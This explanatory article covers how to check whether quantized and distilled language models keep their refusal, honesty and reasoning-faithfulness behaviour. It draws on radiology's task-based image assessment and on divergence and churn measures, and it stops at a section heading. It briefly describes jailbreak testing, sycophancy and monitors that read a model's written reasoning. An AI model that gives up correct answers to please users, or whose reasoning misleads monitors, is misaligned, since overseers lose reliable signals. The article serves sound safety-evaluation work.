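# Checking that quantized and distilled language models keep their safety behavior

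## Compressed models and the claim that they behave the same

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Model compression makes a trained model smaller, so it needs less memory and usually runs faster. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs), with fewer bits than in training. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model.

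Quantization makes models much smaller. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 GB at 16 bits each, more than the biggest single graphics processor could then hold. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight chat model from Meta, from about 15 GiB at 16 bits to about 4.6 GiB in a popular 4-bit format, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

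Developers also train chat models to behave safely, for example by refusing to help with a crime, and they test for this. But they tend to test the full-precision parent model, while many people use a compressed copy. According to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), the usual practice is that "the compressed build inherits the evaluation", and hardly anyone repeats the tests on the copy.

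### How common compressed models are

The best public count of quantized model downloads comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models whose weights anyone can download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) annotated 2,875 of its most downloaded models, which together made up about half of all downloads. Quantized models accounted for 1.1% of those downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. The sample includes image and speech models, and downloads are only a rough proxy for use because one copy may serve many people or none. The figures also leave out the models companies run behind their own chat services. Ferrara estimates that almost every language model with a broad audience is quantized, but he gives no count.

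Growth seems to have continued. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that repositories supporting GGUF, a file format used mostly for quantized models, grew by 464%, while repositories tied to two standard software libraries grew by about 16%. It gives no source for the figure, so the direction is safer to rely on than the number.

The people who compress a model often did not build it. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that repackage other developers' models, partly by quantizing them, drew over 22% of recent downloads. Unsloth, an account of this kind, is now the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The original developer's safety test may therefore not have covered the compressed file that a user runs.

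### Rounding weights to a small grid

Four bits can encode sixteen values. The simplest 4-bit scheme in Kurt's comparison uses the integers from −8 to 7. It takes the weights in blocks of 32, gives each block one scale factor *s*, and stores each weight *w* as the integer *q* nearest to *w*/*s*. When the model runs, the software restores the weight as *s* × *q*. With five weights and a scale of 0.1, chosen so that the largest weight lands on 7, the result is this:

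| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| −0.52 | −5.2 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.02 |

No error can exceed half a step, here 0.05, as long as the weights stay within the grid. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their variance is *s*²/12. Adding one bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

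A single large weight makes rounding less accurate for the other weights that share its scale. If the 0.70 were 2.10, the scale would have to rise to 0.3. Then 0.12 would round to zero, an error six times as large as before, and −0.52 would become −0.60. Quantization formats therefore use many small blocks, each with its own scale.

Real methods differ in how they pick the scale and the rounding:

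- GPTQ runs a small set of texts through the model and records the inputs *X* that reach each layer. It then looks for low-bit weights *Ŵ* that minimize ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖², the squared change in the layer's output, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights still to be rounded so that they offset the error.
- AWQ, which *AWQ* (2023) introduced, starts from the observation that some weights matter far more than others. It finds them by looking at the activations, and rescales their channels before rounding so that they lose less precision. By the account in *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025), as few as 1% of the weights can strongly affect performance, and by default 128 weights share a scale.
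- The GGUF formats belong to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The older ones round each block of 32 weights as in the table, some with an added offset, while the newer "K" formats group 256 weights into a super-block with several scales inside it. Q4_K_M, the 4.6 GiB version above, is the medium-sized 4-bit member of that family.
- Floating-point formats space their grid unevenly, with fine steps near zero and coarse steps further out. A common 8-bit version spends four bits on the exponent and three on the fraction. A common 4-bit version can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which it multiplies by a scale shared across a small block.

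GPTQ and AWQ run a set of texts, called the calibration sample, through the model. This sample determines which errors the methods minimize, although it doesn't train the model in the usual sense. A label such as W4A16 means that the resulting model uses 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

### Training a student on a teacher

Distillation comes in two forms. In the first, the teacher model writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. This requires access only to the teacher's answers, not its internals.

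The second form uses the teacher's output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher is answering a harmful request and the answer so far is "I". It might give 70% to "can't", 20% to "can" and 10% to everything else. Training on text would give the student only one sampled word, most often "can't", while training on probabilities gives it all the percentages and penalizes any difference between its distribution and the teacher's. The student therefore gets far more information from each token, including how close the teacher came to complying.

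*UNICOMP*, a 2026 comparison of compression methods by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, describes a common way to make a student from its teacher. Engineers first prune the teacher by deleting whole layers or narrowing them, then train what remains with the original model as its teacher. A student made this way inherits some of the teacher's weights. Other students start as separately trained models and learn from the teacher only through its outputs.

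### The behaviors at stake and how people test them

Researchers measure refusal more than any other safety behavior. A test needs harmful requests, a judge that labels each response, and a rate computed from the labels. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate, where lower is safer, is the share that draw a harmful answer, often after the tester has used a jailbreak, which disguises the request or adds text meant to defeat the safety training.

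The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. If a model declines 170 of 200 harmful requests, answers 18 harmfully and responds to the other 12 with something vague or garbled, its refusal rate is 85% and its attack success rate is 9%. A badly damaged copy could have a low attack success rate because it can no longer write usable instructions.

A model could reach a perfect refusal rate by declining everything. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal by counting how many harmless requests the model declines. Some of these requests only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

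The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Automatic judges make mistakes, so careful studies check them against people. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger did this on 200 responses. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, matched the human labels 97% of the time, and a smaller classifier trained to spot harmful answers matched them 91% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement widened the gap to 0.957 against 0.714, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If a judge disagrees with people on 9% of responses, a difference of two or three percentage points between a parent model and its compressed copy is hard to interpret unless the judge's errors affect both equally.

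Honesty tests often don't use a judge. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, has a multiple-choice version scored by how much probability the model puts on the true answers. This scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but it is weak evidence of what the model would write in a free response. Other tests measure sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

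The last group consists of behaviors that overseers rely on to notice trouble. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can read it for signs of misconduct. This check is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. One way to test that is to plant a hint in the prompt and count how often the reasoning mentions it in cases where the hint changed the answer.

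### From unchanged benchmarks to unchanged safety

Few people argue explicitly that a compressed model must be as safe as the original. They usually imply it alongside the weaker, well-supported claim that compression barely changes scores on general benchmarks.

Red Hat, a software company that publishes quantized models, made the weaker claim in October 2024 after more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Every quantized version kept over 99% of its parent's average score on a standard set of tests covering mathematics, knowledge, language understanding and truthfulness. Red Hat had tuned its quantization settings on these tests, which would normally make the result suspect, but every version also kept at least 96% on a harder set that had not been used for tuning. Kurt's more recent results are similar. Q4_K_M averaged 69.15 on five benchmarks,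 against 69.47 for the parent, and one 5-bit format scored slightly above the parent, which Kurt treats as probable noise.

Quantization can hurt small models much more than large ones. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. One 4-bit GPTQ version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 lost a quarter of a point on the older set of benchmarks, while a 4-bit GPTQ version of a 1-billion-weight Llama lost ten points, from 47.8 to 37.7. Even the weaker claim is therefore least secure for the small models that fit on phones.

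Neither Red Hat's benchmarks nor Kurt's include a refusal test, so a compressed copy that no longer refused anything could have earned the same averages. One might still expect refusal to survive, because rounding doesn't depend on what a weight is for, and if it leaves arithmetic, common sense and factual knowledge intact, it might leave refusal intact too.

Even for ordinary abilities, a compressed model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. Von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 61.38 to 61.36. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its score fell by about a third, from 30.2 to 19.8. One student model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.87 on MMLU but only 29.95 on grade-school mathematics, where the original scored 76.8.

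Damage to refusal is easier to miss than damage to mathematical ability, partly because refusals are such a small part of what a model does. If one request in a thousand calls for a refusal and a compressed copy wrongly answers half of those, only one response in two thousand is wrong, which is too few to show up in an average over everyday use. The first few words of a response also tend to determine whether it refuses or complies, so a long response can wrongly comply and still closely match the original model's style and fluency.

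Calibration is another weak point. GPTQ penalizes a rounding error only to the extent that it changes a layer's output on the calibration sample. If that sample contains no harmful requests and no refusals, an error that matters mainly for such texts adds little to the penalty, and may remain in exchange for accuracy elsewhere. Ferrara makes this argument about social bias, saying that engineers choose calibration data to preserve capability and that nothing in the procedure rewards fairness. He does not measure the effect, and it could be mild, since a harmful request shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones. The argument also does not apply to formats that round block by block without a calibration sample. If models compressed that way also lose refusals, the rounding itself must be the cause.

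The gap can be wider with distillation. A student trained on a teacher's solutions to mathematics and programming problems may get no examples of the teacher refusing a request. Training on the teacher's output probabilities does not help if none of the prompts call for a refusal. Any safety behavior the student has must then come from its initial weights, and further training on other material can weaken it.

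Experiments have given mixed results on how often compressed models keep their performance but lose their safety behavior. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety, whereas Ferrara's quantized models still refused harmful requests but showed faults in their open-ended answers. A benchmark average could not have distinguished these cases, so the behavior itself has to be tested. Radiologists similarly came to judge a processed image by the diagnoses that readers could make from it.

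## How radiology came to judge images by diagnostic performance

Hospitals process medical images for much the same reasons that people compress language models. They compress scans to save storage and send them faster, and they remove noise so that they can use less radiation. The processed image differs from the original, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. Engineers usually measure the difference pixel by pixel, but that does not show whether a reader would still find the tumor, which is what a radiologist wants to know.

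### Measures of pixel error

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE). For each of the *N* pixels, take the difference between the processed image *x* and a reference image *y*, square it, and average the results:

MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Many papers report its square root, the RMSE, which has the same units as the pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

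PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*d*²/MSE)

Here *d* is the full range of the pixel values, 255 for an 8-bit image. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) works on small windows of the two images. In each window it compares the average brightness, the contrast, and how closely the light and dark patterns match:

SSIM = (2*μₓμᵧ* + *c*₁)(2*σₓᵧ* + *c*₂) / ((*μₓ*² + *μᵧ*² + *c*₁)(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*² + *c*₂))

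The *μ* terms are the means of the two windows, the *σ*² terms are their variances, and *σₓᵧ* is their covariance. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by nearly zero. Identical windows score 1, and software averages the scores over the image.

MSE, PSNR and SSIM measure fidelity, meaning how far one image differs from another, regardless of what the images are for. They are easy to compute, but a bad image can score well on them. Suppose a scan has 512 × 512 pixels, 262,144 in all, with values from 0 to 255. It contains noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a lesion of four pixels, each 40 levels brighter than the tissue around it. The reference is the same scan without noise. Two filters both halve the noise, but one keeps the lesion and the other flattens it into the background. Losing the lesion adds 4 × 40² = 6,400 to the total squared error, or about 0.024 per pixel.

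| Image | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scan | 100.00 | 28.13 dB |
| Filtered, lesion kept | 25.00 | 34.15 dB |
| Filtered, lesion erased | 25.02 | 34.15 dB |

The image without the lesion scores 6 dB better than the noisy scan that still had it. Using SSIM instead hardly helps. If the lesion is a 2 × 2 square, an 11 × 11 window overlaps it in 144 of roughly 260,000 positions, so the average SSIM would fall by less than 0.001 even if the local value dropped from 1 to 0 at all 144.

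The European Society of Radiology's position paper *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) warns more generally that any single score pools evidence from the whole image, so an image can pass even if the region that matters would fail. The society considered SSIM closer to human vision than MSE or PSNR, but wanted any such measure to work on chosen regions as well as on the whole image.

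Fidelity measures can also show a large error when a change is harmless. Adding the same amount to every pixel greatly increases the MSE but barely changes how the picture looks. Whether the shift matters depends on what the image is for. In a CT scan, the pixel values represent how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, so the same shift might be a serious error.

### The four parts of a task-based assessment

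A task-based measure scores how well someone can do a stated task with the processed image. Much of the theory comes from three articles on the "objective assessment of image quality" that the physicist Harrison Barrett and co-workers published between 1990 and 1998. *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (Jha, Myers and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to imaging methods that use neural networks.

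Before measuring anything, the tester has to name a task, a population of cases, an observer and a figure of merit. Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, did this for heart SPECT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow through the heart muscle:

- Task: decide whether the heart muscle has a defect, meaning a patch that takes up too little tracer.
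- Population: 4,800 simulated patients, half of them men and half women, with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake. Half had a defect, of one of four types that differed in size, contrast or position.
- Observer: an algorithm that earlier researchers had checked against human readers on this kind of task.
- Figure of merit: the area under the ROC curve.

Changing any of these can change the conclusion. The European Society of Radiology says, for example, that brain CT scans may tolerate far less compression than ordinary X-rays.

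The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve describes how well an observer separates two groups. Suppose a radiologist rates six scans for suspicion of disease. The three patients with the disease get 9, 7 and 4, and the three without it get 6, 3 and 2. If she reports disease for every rating above 5, she finds two of the three sick patients and raises a false alarm about one of the three healthy ones. If she lowers the threshold to 3.5, she finds all three, still with one false alarm. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold.

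The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here that happens in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC doesn't depend on where the reader sets her threshold. If testers counted only the tumors that readers found, a filter that just made readers quicker to call any scan abnormal would look like an improvement. An ROC curve would also show the extra false alarms. In a plain ROC analysis, though, a reader can get credit for calling a scan abnormal even if she points at the wrong spot. Free-response methods fix this by asking readers to mark and rate each suspicious location.

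### Model observers and the data processing inequality

Algorithms that stand in for the reader go by the name of model observers. The strongest is the ideal observer. It scores each image *g* by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable that exact image would be with a lesion, divided by how probable it would be without one:

Λ(*g*) = *p*(*g* | lesion) / *p*(*g* | no lesion)

No score gives a higher AUC than the likelihood ratio. But computing the ratio requires complete knowledge of how images vary from patient to patient, which nobody has for real scans. Researchers can approximate the ratio for simple simulated images, for example by training a neural network to tell the two classes apart.

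The Hotelling observer needs only Δ, the average difference between images with and without the lesion, and the covariance matrix *K*, which records how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are *w* = *K*⁻¹Δ, so a pixel counts for more if the lesion changes it a lot and for less if it fluctuates a lot anyway. Among observers that only add up weighted pixels, this one has the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square root of Δᵀ*K*⁻¹Δ. Its AUC rises with that ratio.

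*K* is hard to estimate. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, so *K* has almost 17 million entries. A channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to a few numbers. Each channel is a template, and its output is the sum of the image's pixels weighted by that template. With the five channels that Yu and colleagues used, *K* has 25 entries. The channels usually pick out detail at different scales, roughly imitating human vision, and some versions add random noise to the observer's score because people are inconsistent.

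Observers of this kind are used in practice. Racine, Ryckx and colleagues (2018), in *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT*, compared 68 CT scanners at 62 centers by how well a channelized Hotelling observer could detect artificial liver lesions in their images. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) points out that the method is limited to lesions at a known location, whereas a radiologist usually has to search for them.

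The ideal observer matters even where nobody can compute it, because it shows that processing can't make anything detectable that wasn't already detectable in principle. Suppose a filter turns every image *g* into a cleaner image *f*(*g*), and some observer reaches an AUC of 0.9 on the cleaned images. The ideal observer could apply the same filter to *g* and score the result in the same way, so it can reach at least 0.9 on the originals. This is a case of the data processing inequality, and it holds for every filter, including neural networks. A network brings in knowledge from its training images, but the ideal observer is defined as having full knowledge of how the images vary.

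Human readers are not ideal observers, so noise may hide a lesion from them even when the image contains evidence of it. A filter can make that evidence easier to use, but researchers have to test experimentally whether a particular filter helps a particular observer.

### Better scores without better detection

In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran a tightly controlled version of the experiment. They simulated nuclear-medicine images with a random lumpy background, added a faint spot at a known position to half of them, and added noise to all of them. Then they trained denoising networks with 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 images and tested them on another 20,000.

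Deeper networks scored better on the fidelity measures. The RMSE was 75.4 for the noisy images, 13.1 after a 3-layer network and 11.5 after a 13-layer one, while SSIM rose from 0.37 to 0.94 and then 0.95. However, all the main model observers did better at detection on the noisy images than on the denoised ones. The drop grew with network depth for the Hotelling observer and the approximate ideal observer, but depth made little difference for the channelized observer.

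Li and colleagues also built simpler, purely linear networks, for which they could calculate a Hotelling observer's AUC after every layer. The AUC was 0.638 on the noisy images and stayed there until the last layer, where it fell in the deeper networks. It was 0.616 with 15 layers (standard error 0.003). The last layer irreversibly merges 32 intermediate images into one, which seems to have removed some of the evidence for the spot.

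Extra depth caused the most loss for small spots and no statistically significant loss for the largest spot in the experiment. Li and colleagues attribute this to training with squared error, which gives every pixel equal weight, so a large lesion influences the training far more than a small one does. The four-pixel lesion above would have had almost no influence.

They did find that denoising helped when the observer was itself a shallow neural network, which detected the spot better after a 3-layer denoiser than in the noisy images. The benefit disappeared once either network became deeper. The results therefore don't show that denoising always destroys useful evidence in practice. Detecting a faint spot at a known position is also much easier than most diagnoses.

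Yu and colleagues' study of heart scans is closer to clinical practice. They simulated each scan at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it, and trained a separate denoising network for each combination of low dose and defect type, sixteen in all. Denoising significantly improved RMSE and SSIM in all sixteen conditions but did not significantly change the AUC in any of them. In the abstract, they describe detection as "often degraded", which is a stronger claim than those comparisons support. The safer reading is that denoising greatly improved fidelity without improving detection.

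They found that the networks made the scans less variable, which on its own would make a defect easier to detect. But the networks also shrank the average difference between hearts with and without a defect, and this loss of contrast cancelled the gain. If a filter halves both the noise and the contrast, the image looks cleaner but the defect is as hard to find as before. In some scans, the network removed a defect that was visible in both the low-dose and the normal-dose image, and in others it made a healthy heart appear to have one.

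Yu and colleagues do not draw a general conclusion about denoising from this. They tested one common kind of network, trained to minimize squared error, and a network trained with the diagnostic task in mind might do better.

In *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, Kc and Zeng (2024) of the US Food and Drug Administration tested a wider range of methods. They applied three conventional filters and five neural networks to CT scans taken at a quarter of the normal dose. Six of the eight methods raised the PSNR, by 2.4 to 3.8 dB. For the detection task, they simulated scans of a test object containing four faint disks and used a channelized Hotelling observer to detect each disk. After denoising, the disks in quarter-dose scans were still harder to detect than those in normal-dose scans.

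Comparing the denoised quarter-dose scans with normal-dose scans doesn't isolate the effect of denoising, because the normal-dose scans also had four times the radiation. Kc and Zeng also compared the quarter-dose scans before and after denoising and found similar AUCs, so the denoisers did not substantially improve detection or, on the whole, make it worse. One weakness of the study is that the PSNR figures come from a real patient's scans and the detection figures from disks on a plain background, so the two sets of results don't describe the same images.

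### Compressed images and diagnostic acceptability

Hospitals faced the same problem earlier with image compression. Lossless compression restores every pixel exactly, but it typically shrinks a medical image only to a half or a third of its size. Lossy methods such as JPEG and JPEG 2000 shrink it much more by irreversibly rounding off part of the data.

In the early 1990s researchers began to test lossy compression by having radiologists read the compressed images. *Thoracic CT images* (Cosman, Davidson and colleagues, 1994) describes one such test. The team, which included the engineer Robert Gray and the statistician Richard Olshen, compressed 60 chest CT images to six levels. Three radiologists looked for enlarged lymph nodes and lung nodules in the originals and the compressed versions. The researchers then calculated the share of real abnormalities that the radiologists had found and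 the share of their findings that were real. They saw no statistically significant loss of accuracy at compression ratios up to 9:1.

With three readers and 60 images, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Later studies made this easier to judge by reporting a confidence interval. *Free-response receiver operating characteristic evaluation of lossy JPEG2000* (*Radiology*, 2005) describes five radiologists who searched 112 digitized mammograms, uncompressed and compressed at 40:1 and 80:1. Their figure of merit for finding masses on uncompressed images was 0.81. For one of the 80:1 methods, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from uncompressed images ran from −0.055 to 0.034, so the study could not exclude a difference of about 0.05.

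A larger study, *Evaluation of lossy data compression in primary interpretation for full-field digital mammography* (Kovacs, Reicher and colleagues, 2015), narrowed the range. Six experienced readers interpreted 194 cases with and without 80:1 compression. Biopsy had confirmed a cancer smaller than a centimeter in 42% of the cases. The true-positive rate was 0.879 both with and without compression, and the overall figure of merit differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.01). The readers did about equally well even though an 80:1 file keeps little more than 1% of the original data. Judging images by diagnostic performance can therefore lead to accepting a heavily altered image as well as rejecting one that looks clean. At the time, US rules still prohibited lossy compression of mammograms for primary reading, but left it to doctors' judgment for all other medical images.

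Meanwhile, national societies had begun to publish maximum compression ratios. These are some of the limits that the European Society of Radiology collected, where 10 means a compression of 10:1:

| Type of image | UK | Canada (JPEG 2000) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| CT of the head | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| MRI | 5 | 24 | 7 |

The societies roughly agree on which images are easily damaged by compression, but the Canadian limit for MRI is almost five times the British one. The compression ratio is also a crude guide to quality, since two images compressed by the same factor can lose very different amounts of detail.

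In October 2010 the European Society of Radiology held a workshop on irreversible image compression, and in the position paper that followed it proposed the term "diagnostically acceptable irreversible compression". The compressed image may differ from the original as long as a quality system that includes diagnostic evidence establishes that it is good enough for the diagnosis.

The society distinguished this from compression that nobody can see. Radiologists can often read a visibly degraded image correctly, though less confidently. An image that looks unchanged could still have lost the faint texture that a difficult diagnosis depends on, although researchers have studied that risk less. Asking readers to compare images therefore doesn't replace a detection test. For example, *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms* (Destounis, Somerville et al., 2010) had fifteen radiologists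 compare 100 mammograms at different levels of compression. This measured how the images looked to them, not how many cancers they would have found.

Much of the position paper is advice on how to read a compression study, and it is still useful. The advice is to check whether the cases are a "stress" set of hard ones or a "field" set with the usual mixture, how the researchers know which patients were ill, and whether the statistics allow for differences between the people reading the images. A result for tiny calcium deposits in the breast may not hold for masses. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so researchers should state in advance how large a loss their study could detect. They also have to decide how much loss is acceptable, which the society admitted is hard because it depends on the harm a missed diagnosis would do and on what the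 compression saves. A negligible average loss can still conceal a serious one, such as when an inexperienced reader faces a difficult finding.

How much compression is acceptable also depends on who or what reads the image. According to *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*, the Canadian limits rest on a large study with 100 readers, and the Canadian association stated that its research did not cover computer-aided diagnosis. The European society had seen preliminary signs that compression could significantly affect such software. Repeated compression is also a hazard, because an image compressed 10:1 by one method and later 20:1 by another may be far worse than the original compressed once at 20:1.

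The society still included pixel error in its scheme. It suggested computing PSNR for each compressed image, over the whole picture and over regions of interest, and adjusting the compression until the score clears a threshold. The thresholds would be based on diagnostic evidence and corrected over time. PSNR has faults, but it is a better guide than the compression ratio and takes very little computation.

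### The cost of reader studies

The usual objection to reader studies is that they are slow and expensive. Kovacs and colleagues needed 2,328 readings by specialists to test a single level of compression. *Intercomparison of MR-informed PET image reconstruction methods* describes task-based studies as the ultimate test of an image, but uses pixel error and SSIM because radiologists would have taken too long to read so many patients' scans under so many methods. Clinical trials of a new scanning method also expose patients to radiation.

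Simulated trials, also known as virtual clinical trials, avoid much of the cost. Digital bodies replace the patients, a physics simulation replaces the scanner and a model observer replaces the radiologist. The heart study worked this way. A person would have had to make more than 12,000 readings to cover every test image before and after denoising, at each low dose and for each type of defect. Researchers also know for certain which simulated patients have the disease, because they added it themselves, while hospitals often lack that certainty about real patients.

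The results depend on how realistic the simulation is and how well the model observer matches human observers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real scans may contain features that would help a denoiser and that simulated scans lack. A model observer also needs to be checked against people on the same task. Two earlier teams had done this for the heart scans at about a tenth of the normal radiation counts, but the lowest dose in the study was a twentieth. Yu and colleagues recommend using virtual trials to choose which methods to test with human readers.

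## Measures of overall distance between a model and its compressed copy

Engineers who compress language models can run the same text through the parent and the copy, compare the probabilities that the two models give to each next token, and average the differences. The result measures the copy's fidelity to the parent, much as pixel error and PSNR measure a compressed image's fidelity to the original. A simpler approach is to give both models the same test and count the answers that change.

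### Perplexity, divergence and total variation

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Suppose the text has *T* tokens and the model, having read everything before position *t*, gives the token there a probability *p*(*xₜ*). Then

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*xₜ*))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

Perplexity can stay the same when token probabilities change, because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If the parent gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.4 each and the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both models have a perplexity of 2.5. Similar cancellation seems to happen in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that the log-probabilities of quantized models looked like the parent's with symmetric noise added, and symmetric noise of any size does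 not change perplexity.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the whole distributions. With *p* for the parent, *q* for the copy and a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

It is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation (TV) is easier to interpret:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

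Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Testers average both measures over all positions in a text. Both models read the same words up to each position, a procedure called teacher forcing.

In the earlier example, a model has begun its answer to a harmful request with "I" and gives a probability of 70% to "can't", 20% to "can" and 10% to everything else. If its quantized copy gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.027.

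KL divergence is easy to miscalculate for very good copies. When *p* and *q* are close, the formula adds terms that nearly cancel, so rounding errors can exceed the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, traced such errors in PyTorch, which sometimes returns impossible negative values. The fix is to start from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, because summing at higher precision can't undo rounding already present in the probabilities.

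### Flips, net change and churn

A KL divergence of 0.027 means little to most people, so Dutta and colleagues also counted flips. On a test with right and wrong answers, a flip is a gain if the parent was wrong and the copy is right, and a loss if it is the other way round. With *G* gains and *L* losses among *N* questions,

net change = (*G* − *L*)/*N*

churn = (*G* + *L*)/*N*

A copy with 60 gains and 62 losses on 1,000 questions has a net change of only −0.2 percentage points, but its churn is 12.2%.

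Researchers had already sorted the changed answers of compressed image classifiers in this way, according to *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026). Dutta and colleagues appear to have been the first to do so for compressed large language models. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, an 8-bit version of GPTQ that left the activations at 16 bits, produced almost no flips. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20–40% to the flips on multiple-choice tests.

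Gains come close to losses even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which makes them easier to change. On MMLU, the average gap between the first and second choices of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000, those rates would mean 30 losses and 53 changed wrong answers. If a third of the 53 became right, there would be about 18 gains. These would offset more than half of the losses, so accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 4.8% of answers switched between right and wrong.

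New refusals can offset lost ones in the overall refusal rate, but there is little room for this when the parent already declines most harmful requests. If the parent declines 98% of them, the copy can gain at most 2 percentage points, so any larger loss must lower the rate. If the parent declines only 60%, gains could hide a loss of up to 40 points. *HiFA4* (2026), which describes a 4-bit method for part of a model's computation, reports losses separately because gains are often lucky accidents on borderline questions, whereas a loss means that the model can no longer do something it did reliably before.

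Some churn occurs even at 8 bits. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, yet between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction. Switching software at the same precision can also cause churn. In a sample of 1,200 decisions, it changed about 0.8% of the largest model's predictions, as many as the move to 8 bits did. Testers should therefore measure how often the parent's answers change without compression before attributing churn to compression.

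Very small models are less stable when quantized. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantization of a model with 0.6 billion weights. The 8-bit copy gave a different answer from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of 8,398 questions. A 6-bit copy was about as accurate as the 8-bit one (49.8% against 49.5%), but their answers differed on 15.8% of the questions.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed another measure, correctness agreement (CA), which is the share of questions that both models get right. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, the churn is *a* + *b* − 2CA. Two models that each score 60% may both be right on as many as 60% of the questions or as few as 20%, so the churn could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

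The highest agreement they found was 0.682, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on science questions. They report this as a flip rate of 31.8%, which includes questions that both models got wrong. The parent scored 0.808 and the copy 0.710, so the churn was 0.808 + 0.710 − 2 × 0.682 = 0.154, or 15.4%. Even 15.4% may overstate the effect of quantization. Accuracy fell by about ten points from the parent to the 8-bit copy, then stayed level down to 4 bits. Rounding is unlikely to cause this pattern, so the parent and the copies may have run in different software or been scored differently.

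### How far probabilities must move to change the top choice

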